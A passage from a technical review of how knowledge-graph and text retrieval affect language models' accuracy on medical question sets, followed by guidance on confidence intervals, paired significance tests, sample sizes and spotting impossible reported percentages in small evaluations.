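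The results on their other questions were mixed. They counted an answer as a close match if its vector had a similarity of at least 0.90 to the reference answer's. On 201 questions about which substance in the body a drug affects, GPT-4o's close matches rose from 14.9% to 26.4%. On 842 questions asking for a drug that treats a given disease by acting on a given biological process, close matches rose only from 15.3% to 17.1%, and a paired test found no systematic difference. The answer key may be part of the problem, since it lists only one drug per question and several drugs often treat a disease through the same process.

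Joy and Su also marked the drugs, diseases and processes in each question beforehand and matched them to identifiers, so the system skipped two steps that often fail. They separately tested a GPT-3.5 program that finds the names, and it found all of them in 89% to 99% of the questions. They haven't yet tested the complete system with it.

### Weaker models usually gain more

Within each of these studies, the weaker models tend to gain more. *EpiGraph* (2026), a study of epilepsy, contains both an example of this pattern and an exception to it. Its graph has 24,324 nodes and 32,009 triples, drawn from 48,166 papers and seven clinical resources. The researchers tested six models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from recent papers left out of the graph, and on 151 questions about choosing a drug for a patient with a certain genetic variant.

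| Test | Weaker model's gain | Stronger model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Soman and colleagues, multiple choice | Llama 2 13B, 22 points | GPT-4, 6 points |
| Joy and Su, genes | GPT-4o mini, 24.8 points | GPT-4o, 8.8 points |
| *EpiGraph*, recent papers | Mistral Small 3.1, 10 points | Claude Sonnet 4, 4 points |
| *EpiGraph*, drugs and genetic variants | Mistral Small 3.1, 13 points | Claude Sonnet 4, 16 points |

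In the gene test, grounding removed about half of GPT-4o mini's errors and 29% of GPT-4o's, so the weaker model's larger gain is only partly due to its having more errors to fix. Grounding can also make up for using a smaller model, since GPT-4o mini with the databases (75.8%) beat GPT-4o without them (69.8%).

All six models in the *EpiGraph* study gained between 13 and 17 points on the questions about genetic variants when given the graph. The researchers infer that models of every size lack this knowledge. That is plausible for Mistral, which scored 38% without the graph when guessing would score 25%, but less so for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 66%. The researchers wrote the questions from two sets of guidelines, and one of them, from the International League Against Epilepsy, was also used to build the graph. Some of the gain may therefore come from models retrieving the same information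 the questions were written from.

The paper also overstates its gains on the recent-paper questions. It reports an average gain of 11.3 percentage points, but 11.3% is the average relative increase. The average gain in percentage points is 6.7.

### PrimeKG and the MedQA exam questions

In a Nature Medicine study by Vishwanath and colleagues, physicians rated general-purpose models above OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two clinical tools that retrieve medical sources before answering. This result raised the question of whether retrieval helps a strong model at all. The general-purpose models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru note that the clinical tools also did no better than a search engine's AI summaries.

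This is weak evidence about retrieval itself. The products differ in their underlying models, instructions and sources, and a weaker model could explain the whole gap. Spichak (2026), in a news article for the Journal of Medical Internet Research, quotes UpToDate's complaint that the sample was "limited" and "non-reproducible" and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. Vishwanath and colleagues had published their grading criteria and some sample questions, but not the full set of clinical questions.

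Mandarapu and Kunkunuru ran a more controlled test. They develop the graph database that they tested, so a result showing no benefit goes against their commercial interest. They loaded PrimeKG into the database and gave four OpenAI models the same 150 MedQA questions in three ways. Each model answered alone, with facts about the nodes most similar to the question, and with the results of an agent's search. The agent, always GPT-4.1, matched names to nodes, wrote Cypher queries and had up to two chances to fix a query that failed or returned nothing. These are the shares of right answers:

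| Model | Alone | Facts about similar nodes | Agent's query results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

The largest change, a drop of 3.4 points, amounts to five questions. An earlier trial with eight questions had suggested large effects, but they disappeared in the full test. In a second full run, no change was larger than 5.5 points. A test of 150 questions could miss a real gain or loss of a few points. The choice of questions alone shifts scores by about that much, since GPT-5.2 got 92.7% here and 90.0% on a different sample of 500 MedQA questions.

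Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that PrimeKG's facts were redundant because the models had learned them in training. This is a good explanation for GPT-5.2, which missed only 11 questions, but a less convincing one for GPT-4.1 nano, which missed 43. Nano evidently lacked something it needed to answer those questions, and the graph didn't supply it in a form it could use.

PrimeKG may not contain what the harder questions need. Many MedQA questions describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step, while a PrimeKG edge links two things but doesn't indicate when the link matters. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru report that 82% of the agent's queries succeeded, meaning they returned something. They give an example in which the agent found the right antibiotics for a case of diphtheria, but don't report how often the results contained the fact needed to answer the question.

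Two studies, however, reported gains on MedQA. Zhang and colleagues found that all five of their models improved when given facts from the literature, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained the most. *EpiGraph* includes neurology questions from MedQA, on which GPT-4o rose from 72% to 81% with the graph and Claude Sonnet 4 from 70% to 79%. A specialised or literature-based graph may therefore suit exam questions better than PrimeKG does. But GPT-4o's score without the graph looks low, since the smaller GPT-4o mini got 82.7% in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's test. The neurology questions may be harder, or the version without the graph may have been weaker than it needed to be.

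### Invented facts and new drugs

To test facts that no model could have learned, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru made up a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms and wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from it, with four options each. They also built a mixed graph from 24 textbook facts, each linking a disease to its drug, and 80 invented ones. In each cell, the first figure is the model's score alone and the second is its score with the agent's query results:

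| Model | Invented facts only | Mixed test, textbook facts | Mixed test, invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23.3% → 98.7% | 100% → 100% | 22.5% → 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 25.0% → 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 32.5% → 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.3% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 31.2% → 100% |

The models were almost always right about the invented facts with the graph and were guessing without it. Without the graph, GPT-5.2 did no better than the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. When the researchers regenerated the fictional graph with other random seeds, the average gain stayed close to 77 points.

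The mixed test varies only the kind of fact, so it is good evidence that grounding helps when the model doesn't know the answer. The lack of gain on the textbook facts is less informative, because Mandarapu and Kunkunuru chose facts that the models reliably knew, and a model that scores 100% cannot improve. Many real questions fall between these extremes, because a model may have seen a fact only a few times or learned an outdated version. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru didn't test such cases, and say that a test with graded levels of prior knowledge would be needed.

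A program with no language model looked up each answer in the mixed graph and matched it to an option. It got 100% on both kinds of fact, but it needed code written specially for these question types.

In a further test, giving a model written descriptions improved its accuracy as much as using a graph. The researchers asked two questions about each of 40 invented facts that appeared only in the descriptions. The model got 20% right alone and 100% with the relevant description in its prompt. Accuracy was also 100% when an agent first extracted the facts into a graph and a program then looked them up. The graph version needed 40 model calls instead of 80, because the second question about each fact could reuse the stored answer. Neither version had to search for the right description among thousands, as a real system would.

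It is harder to write questions about real drugs that a model can't answer without the graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru took 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after the training data of most of the tested models ended, and asked which drug treats a given condition. The models got about 84% right without the graph. Drug names follow international naming rules, and some endings indicate the type of drug. For example, a name ending in "-trelvir" suggests an antiviral for COVID-19, and one ending in "-penem" suggests an antibiotic.

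Names probably don't explain every success. The models matched tividenofusp alfa to Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, about 83% of the time, although the name gives little hint of it. Researchers usually publish trial results years before a drug's approval, so the models' training data may have covered some of these drugs. The clearest failure was pivekimab sunirine, for a rare blood cancer, which the models got right only once in 12 attempts without the graph. A test that uses recent approvals as novel facts should therefore count only the questions the model gets wrong without the graph.

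Simple graph retrieval can add little even when the questions cover new findings. It raised Qwen2.5-72B's score by only about two points on the questions that Lin and colleagues made from recent preprints. Their graph contained the answers, so the retrieval must have missed many of them or returned them in a form the model couldn't use. The invented-fact test avoided this problem by asking short questions that matched the graph's relations exactly.

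Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested no model newer than GPT-5.2, but Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the newer GPT-6-Luna on the STaRK questions. The graph's edges helped mostly with questions that the model couldn't answer from memory.

### Retrieved text can lower a score

Retrieving text passages instead of graph facts doesn't reliably help either. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions. They used four search methods and four text collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, doctors' online answers to patients, and Yahoo Answers. Each model received the five highest-ranked passages.

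Seven of the sets need written answers, which the researchers scored by word overlap with a reference answer. The best collection raised a model's average ROUGE-L score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by at most 1.18 points. The main exception was BioASQ, where PubMed abstracts raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 21.65 to 27.43. BioASQ's experts write their questions from PubMed, so this was the best match between questions and sources.

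The abstract describes the effect of retrieval as small improvements, typically within 1 to 2 points. That fits the written answers better than the multiple-choice questions, on which retrieval mostly did harm. This table gives average accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge:

| Model | No retrieval | Best text collection | Worst text collection |
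|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 80.9% | 77.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 72.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 86.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.9% | 84.0% |

Text retrieval lowered accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and text collection, and by more than 2 points in 12 of them. Only Llama 3.1 70B improved, by half a point at most. Nourbakhsh and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which text retrieval raised accuracy by up to 18% in tests with models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B.

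Some of the figures look odd. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.8% on MedQA without retrieval, higher than GPT-4o mini in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's test. When the researchers put ten solved examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell to 10%, well below chance. A score that low usually means the model stopped giving answers the grading program could read. Long retrieved passages may have had a milder version of the same effect, so some of the losses may come from answer format rather than bad medical reasoning.

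Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the main problem is the models' weak use of evidence. To examine this, they chose 100 PubMedQA questions for which a language model had judged that every search method found enough information to answer. They then tested the models again after adding 20 unrelated documents. These are the results with keyword search, where each percentage point is one question:

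| Model | No retrieval | Relevant passages | With 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The two Llama models used the relevant passages well, but the Qwen models didn't benefit from them. Every model scored lower with unrelated documents than without retrieval. The judge may have labeled too many passages as sufficient, which would make the models look worse at using evidence than they are. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't directly measure whether the models relied on the passages.

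In the invented-fact test, GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, got 98.7% right when it received the result of a precise query, so even small models can use a short, clear fact. Models seem to struggle when the useful fact is one of many, or when they have to work out how it applies to a patient. A graph query that returns three drugs may therefore be easier for a model to use than five abstracts, if the query is right.

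### Poor graphs and poor summaries

A model can also fail because the graph is wrong or incomplete. *Dissecting GraphRAG*, a 2026 study by Nishida, Munne and colleagues at the Japanese research institute RIKEN and two universities, measured this effect. The researchers started with 1,500 PubMed abstracts in which experts had marked every statement that a chemical causes a disease. They used these statements to generate 384 questions, such as which chemicals cause a certain heart defect, and measured the share of the right answers that GPT-4o found. Every question has at least two right answers and some have more than 100, so the scores are low.

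The researchers built the graph in three ways, using the experts' own annotations, small models fine-tuned to extract facts, and GPT-4o mini prompted to extract them. In a standard set-up, GPT-4o found 11.7% of the answers with the experts' graph, 7.7% with the fine-tuned models' graph and 4.8% with GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini found 90% of the real relations between chemicals and diseases, and the fine-tuned models found 70%. But only 38% of the relations GPT-4o mini extracted were correct, compared with 66% for the fine-tuned models. A graph with many true facts can therefore still be a poor source if it also has many false ones.

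How the system presented the facts mattered even more. The standard set-up divides the graph into clusters and has a language model summarise each one. Even with the experts' facts, this did slightly worse than retrieving the original text, and the summaries often left facts out or added false ones. When Nishida and colleagues instead grouped each node with its direct neighbours and listed the facts with a fixed template, the share of answers found rose from 11.7% to 56.7%. With the same improvements, GPT-4o mini's graph reached 28.0%.

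Nishida and colleagues credit the 56.7% to the fine-tuned models in one passage, but their tables list it under the experts' annotations. The difference matters because the questions came from those annotations, so a system using them always has the answers available. The score measures how well the presentation can work with a perfect graph, and isn't a fair estimate of the advantage over text retrieval.

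Many graphs in this field contain errors like those that GPT-4o mini made. Zhang and colleagues had two experts check 2,767 of the triples that their model extracted from abstracts, and both rated just over 86% as valid. Their program also keeps only one relation for each pair of entities, so it would lose a fact about some heart drugs, which can both treat and cause an irregular heartbeat. Even so, their graph produced larger gains than SemMedDB, an older graph of facts extracted from PubMed, with the same retrieval method and prompts. Because only the graph changed, this comparison is better evidence that the choice of graph matters than the gains over an ungrounded model are.

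Joy and Su looked for the causes of individual failures by examining the questions on which GPT-4o mini did worse with the databases than without them. In most cases, either the right fact was retrieved but hidden among many less specific ones, or the databases lacked a link needed to answer the question. Sorting errors this way takes little effort on a small test and can show whether to improve the graph, the retrieval or the model.

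## How to tell a real gain from chance on a small test set

Before their main experiment, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested grounding on eight MedQA questions. The weakest model gained 25 points, the gain shrank as the models got stronger, and the strongest model lost 12.5 points. This trend disappeared when they tested 200 questions, though it was plausible because weaker models usually gain more.

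With eight questions, each answer is worth 12.5 points, so the 25-point gain was two answers and the loss was one. Suppose grounding changes a fifth of a model's answers, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, so the average effect is zero. A net change of two or more answers out of eight, in either direction, would still occur more than one time in five. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru registered their plan in advance and credit this with catching the false trend. Most published tests in this field are larger, but many have only 50 to 300 questions, so chance can still produce a convincing gain.

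### What a "plus or minus" covers

A score can change with the choice of questions, the training seed, the wording of the prompt and the random sampling of tokens, but the "±" after it usually covers only one or two of these.

The temperature setting controls how randomly the program chooses tokens. The program divides each token's score by the temperature before applying softmax. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 2 and 1, "ivermectin" has a 67% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 87% chance at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely token.

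Prompt wording can change a score a great deal. Pusch and Conrad tried five versions of their basic prompt with GPT-4 Turbo on the same 50 questions. The model got 45 to 47 right with four of them, but only 34 with a simplified version that left out the detailed instructions. A confidence interval calculated from the 47 right answers would not include 34.

GALAX's ± figures cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same cell lines. The gain that Mandarapu and Kunkunuru report on invented facts, 76.6 ± 2.9 points, combines results from three versions of the fictional graph and four models. Each version brought new questions, so the ± reflects differences between both questions and models, but not the effect of prompt wording. *K-Paths* gives no ±. Its language models always picked the most likely token, which removes randomness from sampling, but the paper reports no repeated training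 runs or alternative prompts.

### The interval around one score

The effect of drawing different questions can be calculated from a single run. If a system gets a share p of n questions right, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the 47 out of 50 that GPT-4 Turbo got right, p is 0.94, and the formula gives (0.978 ± 0.076) / 1.077, or about 84% to 98%. If researchers drew many sets of 50 questions from the same source and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true accuracy.

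Many papers use the simpler textbook formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the fraction of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For 47 correct out of 50 it gives 87% to 101%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. For 50 out of 50 it gives 100% ± 0, which would mean the system could never make a mistake, while the Wilson interval is 93% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested textbook confidence intervals on simulated data with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson interval stayed close to 95%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval after simulating tests of 15 to 100 questions.

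Both papers warn against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the test's questions thousands of times and measures how much the score varies. With few questions, its confidence intervals are usually too narrow.

The Wilson formula works only for proportions, such as accuracy or Hit@1. To get an interval for an F1 score calculated from pooled counts, Bowyer and colleagues add one to each of the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. They then draw 2,000 sets of proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with those four totals as its parameters, calculate F1 for each set, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the F1 values.

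### Comparing two systems

When a paper gives only total scores, a reader can calculate a rough interval for the difference between two systems:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

On the 252 PharmacotherapyDB pairs in *K-Paths*, graph paths raised the prompted Llama 3.1 8B from 146 right answers to 175, a gain of 11.5 percentage points with an interval of about 3 to 20. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. After fine-tuning, the model with definitions got 206 right and the one with paths got 198. The difference of 3.2 points has an interval of about −4 to 10, so we can't tell from this test which version is better.

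This formula treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. When both systems answer the same questions, McNemar's test is a better method because it looks at the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If the systems were equally good, each such question would be like a coin toss, and the test calculates how often fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

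GPT-4 Turbo got 47 of Pusch and Conrad's 50 questions right and GPT-4o got 40. If GPT-4 Turbo alone was right on eight questions and GPT-4o alone on one, those nine questions are like nine coin tosses that split 8 to 1. The chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 9) / 512, or 0.039. This exact test is a little too cautious when there are few tosses. Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split (here 9/512) and gives 0.021.

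Pusch and Conrad report only the totals, which leave four possible splits:

| Only GPT-4 Turbo right | Only GPT-4o right | Exact p | Mid-p | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 2.8 to 24.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 1.5 to 25.4 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.4 to 26.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.092 | 0.057 | −0.7 to 27.6 |

The same two scores can therefore fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, depending on numbers that most papers leave out. The intervals in the last column use a method called Bonett–Price, which did best in Arawjo's simulations of paired right-or-wrong scores. If b questions went one way and c the other, add one to each count and use n + 2 in place of n:

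d = (b − c) / (n + 2), and the interval is d ± 1.96 × √(((b + c + 2)/(n + 2) − d²) / (n + 2))

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired scores. Arawjo found that the method's coverage (how often its intervals contain the true value) was worse in the most difficult cases and fell beyond about 125 questions.

The total number of correct answers from each model is sometimes enough to tell whether a gain is significant, even without knowing how many pairs only one model got right. For the prompted models in *K-Paths*, the totals allow at most 106 pairs that only the model with paths got right and 77 that only the model without them got right, so p is at most about 0.03. For the fine-tuned models, p falls below 0.05 only if they disagreed on 16 pairs or fewer. They had different training inputs and each got about 50 pairs wrong, so they almost certainly disagreed on more than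 16, which would put p above 0.05.

Joy and Su report that grounding corrected 119 of GPT-4o's answers to their 798 gene questions and made 49 correct ones wrong. With these counts, McNemar's test gives a p-value far below 0.001, and the paired interval for the 8.8-point gain is 5.6 to 11.9 points. Without them, the interval would be about 4.5 to 13 points.

These calculations treat the questions as independent. PharmacotherapyDB covers only 97 diseases, so many of the 252 test pairs share a disease, and a model that is wrong about one disease may get several pairs wrong. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the average number of questions per disease and r is the correlation between results for the same disease, with 0 meaning none. If the pairs are spread over all 97 diseases, m is 2.6. With an r of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, the interval for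 the prompted gain widens to about 1 to 22 points.

The grouping of questions can change conclusions even on very large tests. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined ten models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. By Kotawala's standard, the test was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs. When Kotawala corrected for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects, it was too small to separate six.

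### How many questions a test needs

Researchers can estimate the number of questions before running a test. By convention, they look for p below 0.05 and want an 80% chance of finding a gain that really exists. The number of questions is then about

7.85 × V / d²

where d is the gain and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If the two systems answer different questions, V is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), or about 0.32 when both are near 80%. If they answer the same questions, V is roughly the share of questions on which one is right and the other wrong.

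To detect a gain of 3 percentage points near 80% accuracy, with 80% power at the two-sided 5% significance level, each system needs to answer about 2,800 questions (7.85 × 0.32 / 0.0009). If both systems answer the same questions and only one is right on a tenth of them, about 870 questions are enough.

| Real gain | Different questions, per system | Same questions, disagree on 20% | Same questions, disagree on 10% |
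|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2,800 | 1,700 | 870 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 630 | 310 |
| 10 points | 250 | 160 | 80 |

Kotawala found a similar reduction in the number of questions needed across 40 real comparisons between models. The formula for models tested on different questions required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

Kotawala also describes an easy mistake with standard calculators. G*Power, R's pwr package and a classic textbook formula are meant for separate samples, and users may try to adapt the result to paired data by multiplying it by 1 minus the correlation between the two systems' scores. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

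The formula can also be rearranged to give the smallest gain a test is likely to detect. With 150 questions and disagreement on a tenth of them, it is about 7 points. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru compared models with and without PrimeKG on 150 MedQA questions and found no effect, which is good evidence against a gain of 10 points but weak evidence against one of 3.

If the true gain equals the observed gain, a test that only just reaches p = 0.05 has about half the questions the sample-size formula requires, and a repeat with the same number of new questions would miss that threshold about half the time.

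### Repeating the runs

Some researchers run the same questions several times and apply a t-test to the runs. Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues did this in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (2026). They built three graphs from PubMed abstracts, one on type 2 diabetes, one on Alzheimer's disease, and one on both. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions from the combined graph and 110 about facts that the two single-disease graphs share. The team tested seven models without a graph and with five combinations of graphs, at temperatures of 0, 0.2 and 0.5.

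Adding more graphs didn't reliably help. The Alzheimer's graph alone raised the average F1 by 0.006, and every other choice of graphs lowered it by 0.01 to 0.04. Adding the diabetes graph to the Alzheimer's graph cut the precision of one model, Mixtral 8x7B, from 0.90 to 0.82 on the first set. Anuyah and colleagues suggest that larger collections supply related but irrelevant facts that distract the model.

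To compare each grounded version with the ungrounded model, they used t-tests over "three independent runs". These appear to be the runs at the three temperatures, since they describe only one run at each. The test statistic is

t = (average with graph − average without) / √(s₁²/3 + s₂²/3)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the three scores in each group. Every run uses the same questions, so these standard deviations contain nothing about how the scores would change with other questions. Suppose a model gets 67, 67 and 68 of 110 questions right without the graph, and 69, 69 and 70 with it. Then t is 4.2 and p is about 0.01. Yet the gain is two answers. Even if the graph corrected two answers and spoiled none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. In the extreme case, a model that gives identical answers in every run has a standard deviation of zero, and a difference of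 one answer makes t infinite.

The published results show the same problem. Claude 3 Haiku's gain with all three graphs on the 110 questions is starred as significant, but its accuracy rose only from 61% to 62%, about one question. With the same graphs, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the 100 questions fell from 83% to 65%, and that drop has no star, presumably because its scores varied more with temperature. In a single run, a drop from 83 to 65 correct answers would be significant under McNemar's test, regardless of which questions the model got wrong with and without the graphs.

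Anuyah and colleagues acknowledge that three runs give the test little power to detect small effects. More runs would increase that power but would still use the same 210 questions. A better approach is to average each question's results over the runs and then compare the two systems question by question.

### Whether grounding makes answers steadier

The same experiment gives some indirect evidence about consistency, because Anuyah and colleagues counted how often F1 changed when they raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5. Each row covers 14 combinations of model and question set:

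| Graphs supplied | F1 rose | F1 fell | No change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 2 | −0.02 |
| Diabetes | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Alzheimer's | 3 | 10 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Combined subject | 3 | 8 | 3 | −0.02 |
| Diabetes and Alzheimer's | 3 | 10 | 1 | −0.03 |
| All three | 3 | 9 | 2 | −0.03 |

There is no sign that the graphs made the scores steadier. Anuyah and colleagues call the diabetes graph the most stable, but its median change is zero only because the rises and falls balanced out. The score changed in all 14 cases. The largest drops, of 0.21 to 0.25, came from Mistral 7B with a graph. A single run at each temperature is not enough to separate the effect of temperature from ordinary randomness.

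A model could also get 80% right on two runs while getting different questions wrong each time, so a steady score doesn't mean that the answers are steady. A direct test of consistency would count the questions on which all the repeated answers agree, with separate counts for right and wrong answers.

Grounding may help most where the model is guessing. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that, without a graph, their models matched the new drug navepegritide to the growth disorder achondroplasia only about half the time over repeated trials. The models almost always missed pivekimab sunirine without the graph and answered correctly with it, although the paper doesn't give the number of grounded attempts. A program that looks a fact up with a fixed query gives the same answer every time. If a model writes its own query, the query can vary between runs, so the answer can vary even when the fact in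 the graph stays the same.

### Errors in the marking

A larger test set does not correct bias in the grading. If a language model grades the answers and slightly favours the longer ones that a grounded system tends to write, adding questions only makes the false gain look more certain.

Arawjo shows that a judge can agree closely with human raters and still produce false positives. In simulations with ratings on a scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. A likely reason is that when a judge makes little random error, even a small bias looks statistically significant.

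Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human marks on a random sample to correct the judge's score. Suppose a judge marks 80% of 400 answers as right. On a random sample of 50 of the 400, the judge marks 84% as right and human raters mark 76%. The judge's score on the sample is 8 points too high, so the simplest correction lowers the overall score to 72%. More refined versions give the judge's marks less weight when they predict the human marks poorly. The confidence interval also has to include the uncertainty from having only 50 human marks. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human marks.

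### Many comparisons and tuning on the test questions

When there are no real differences, a threshold of 0.05 gives one false positive in 20 comparisons on average, and 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of giving at least one. Anuyah and colleagues tested seven models with five choices of graphs on two question sets, which makes 70 comparisons with the ungrounded models. If grounding made no difference, about 3.5 of these would be starred as significant by chance. The tables have 33 stars, 26 of them for drops, so false positives at this rate can't explain most of them. However, the t-test ignores the variation that comes from the choice of questions, and that may explain many.

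Anuyah and colleagues report no correction for these 70 comparisons, although they applied the Holm method to their temperature tests. That method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/70, the next smallest with 0.05/69 and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. At most four of the 33 starred results would pass.

Simple corrections for multiple comparisons can be too strict when all the systems answer the same questions, because the comparisons overlap heavily. Arawjo points out that testing eight models with five prompts each produces 780 possible pairwise comparisons, and recommends methods such as Romano–Wolf that take the overlap into account. Researchers can also choose one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

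Trying several versions of a system and reporting the best has a similar effect, even without a significance test. Pusch and Conrad developed their tailored prompt for Llama 3 70B by trying several prompts on the same 50 questions they used to measure its gain, from 23 right (46%) to 37 (74%). If eight prompts all had a true accuracy of 70% and their scores on 50 questions varied independently, the best would score about 79% on average. Scores on shared questions vary together, so the real effect is smaller. The 28-point improvement is too large to be only luck, but the prompt would probably score below 74% on new questions.

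### Checking whether a percentage is possible

Readers can check a reported percentage against the size of the test. A system that answers each of 30 questions once can score 25/30 (83.3%) or 26/30 (86.7%), but nothing in between.

None of the exact-match scores that Sarabadani and colleagues report for GPT-5.1 with a graph fits:

| Reported | Questions | Nearest possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 47 right = 94%, 48 right = 96% |
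| 88% | 70 | 61 right = 87.1%, 62 right = 88.6% |
| 85% | 30 | 25 right = 83.3%, 26 right = 86.7% |

The 88% is possible if the researchers dropped the decimals instead of rounding, but the other two percentages are still impossible. Of the 30 exact-match scores in the paper, 16 are impossible with ordinary rounding, and 10 remain impossible if the decimals were dropped. The scores may be averages over several runs, or some questions may be missing from the totals. An impossible percentage means the description of the test is incomplete or contains an error, but it doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

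A reader can check whether a reported percentage matches a whole number of right answers only when the possible scores are further apart than the rounding. This requires fewer than 100 questions for whole percentages and fewer than 1,000 for percentages with one decimal. For example, *K-Paths* reports an accuracy of 66.82% for one version of R-GCN on the 252 PharmacotherapyDB pairs, but 168 right answers would give 66.67% and 169 would give 67.06%. The MedQA scores in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru all fit 150 questions, so a reader can tell they come from 150 and not 200.

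Sarabadani and colleagues also say they calculated bootstrap intervals and ran McNemar tests with a correction for multiple comparisons, but they give none of the results. Based on the percentages they report, the rough interval for GPT-5.1's 8-point gain on the 70 questions that need several linked facts is −4 to 20 points. For its 7-point gain on the 30 reasoning questions, where each answer changes the score by 3.3 points, the rough interval is −13 to 27 points.
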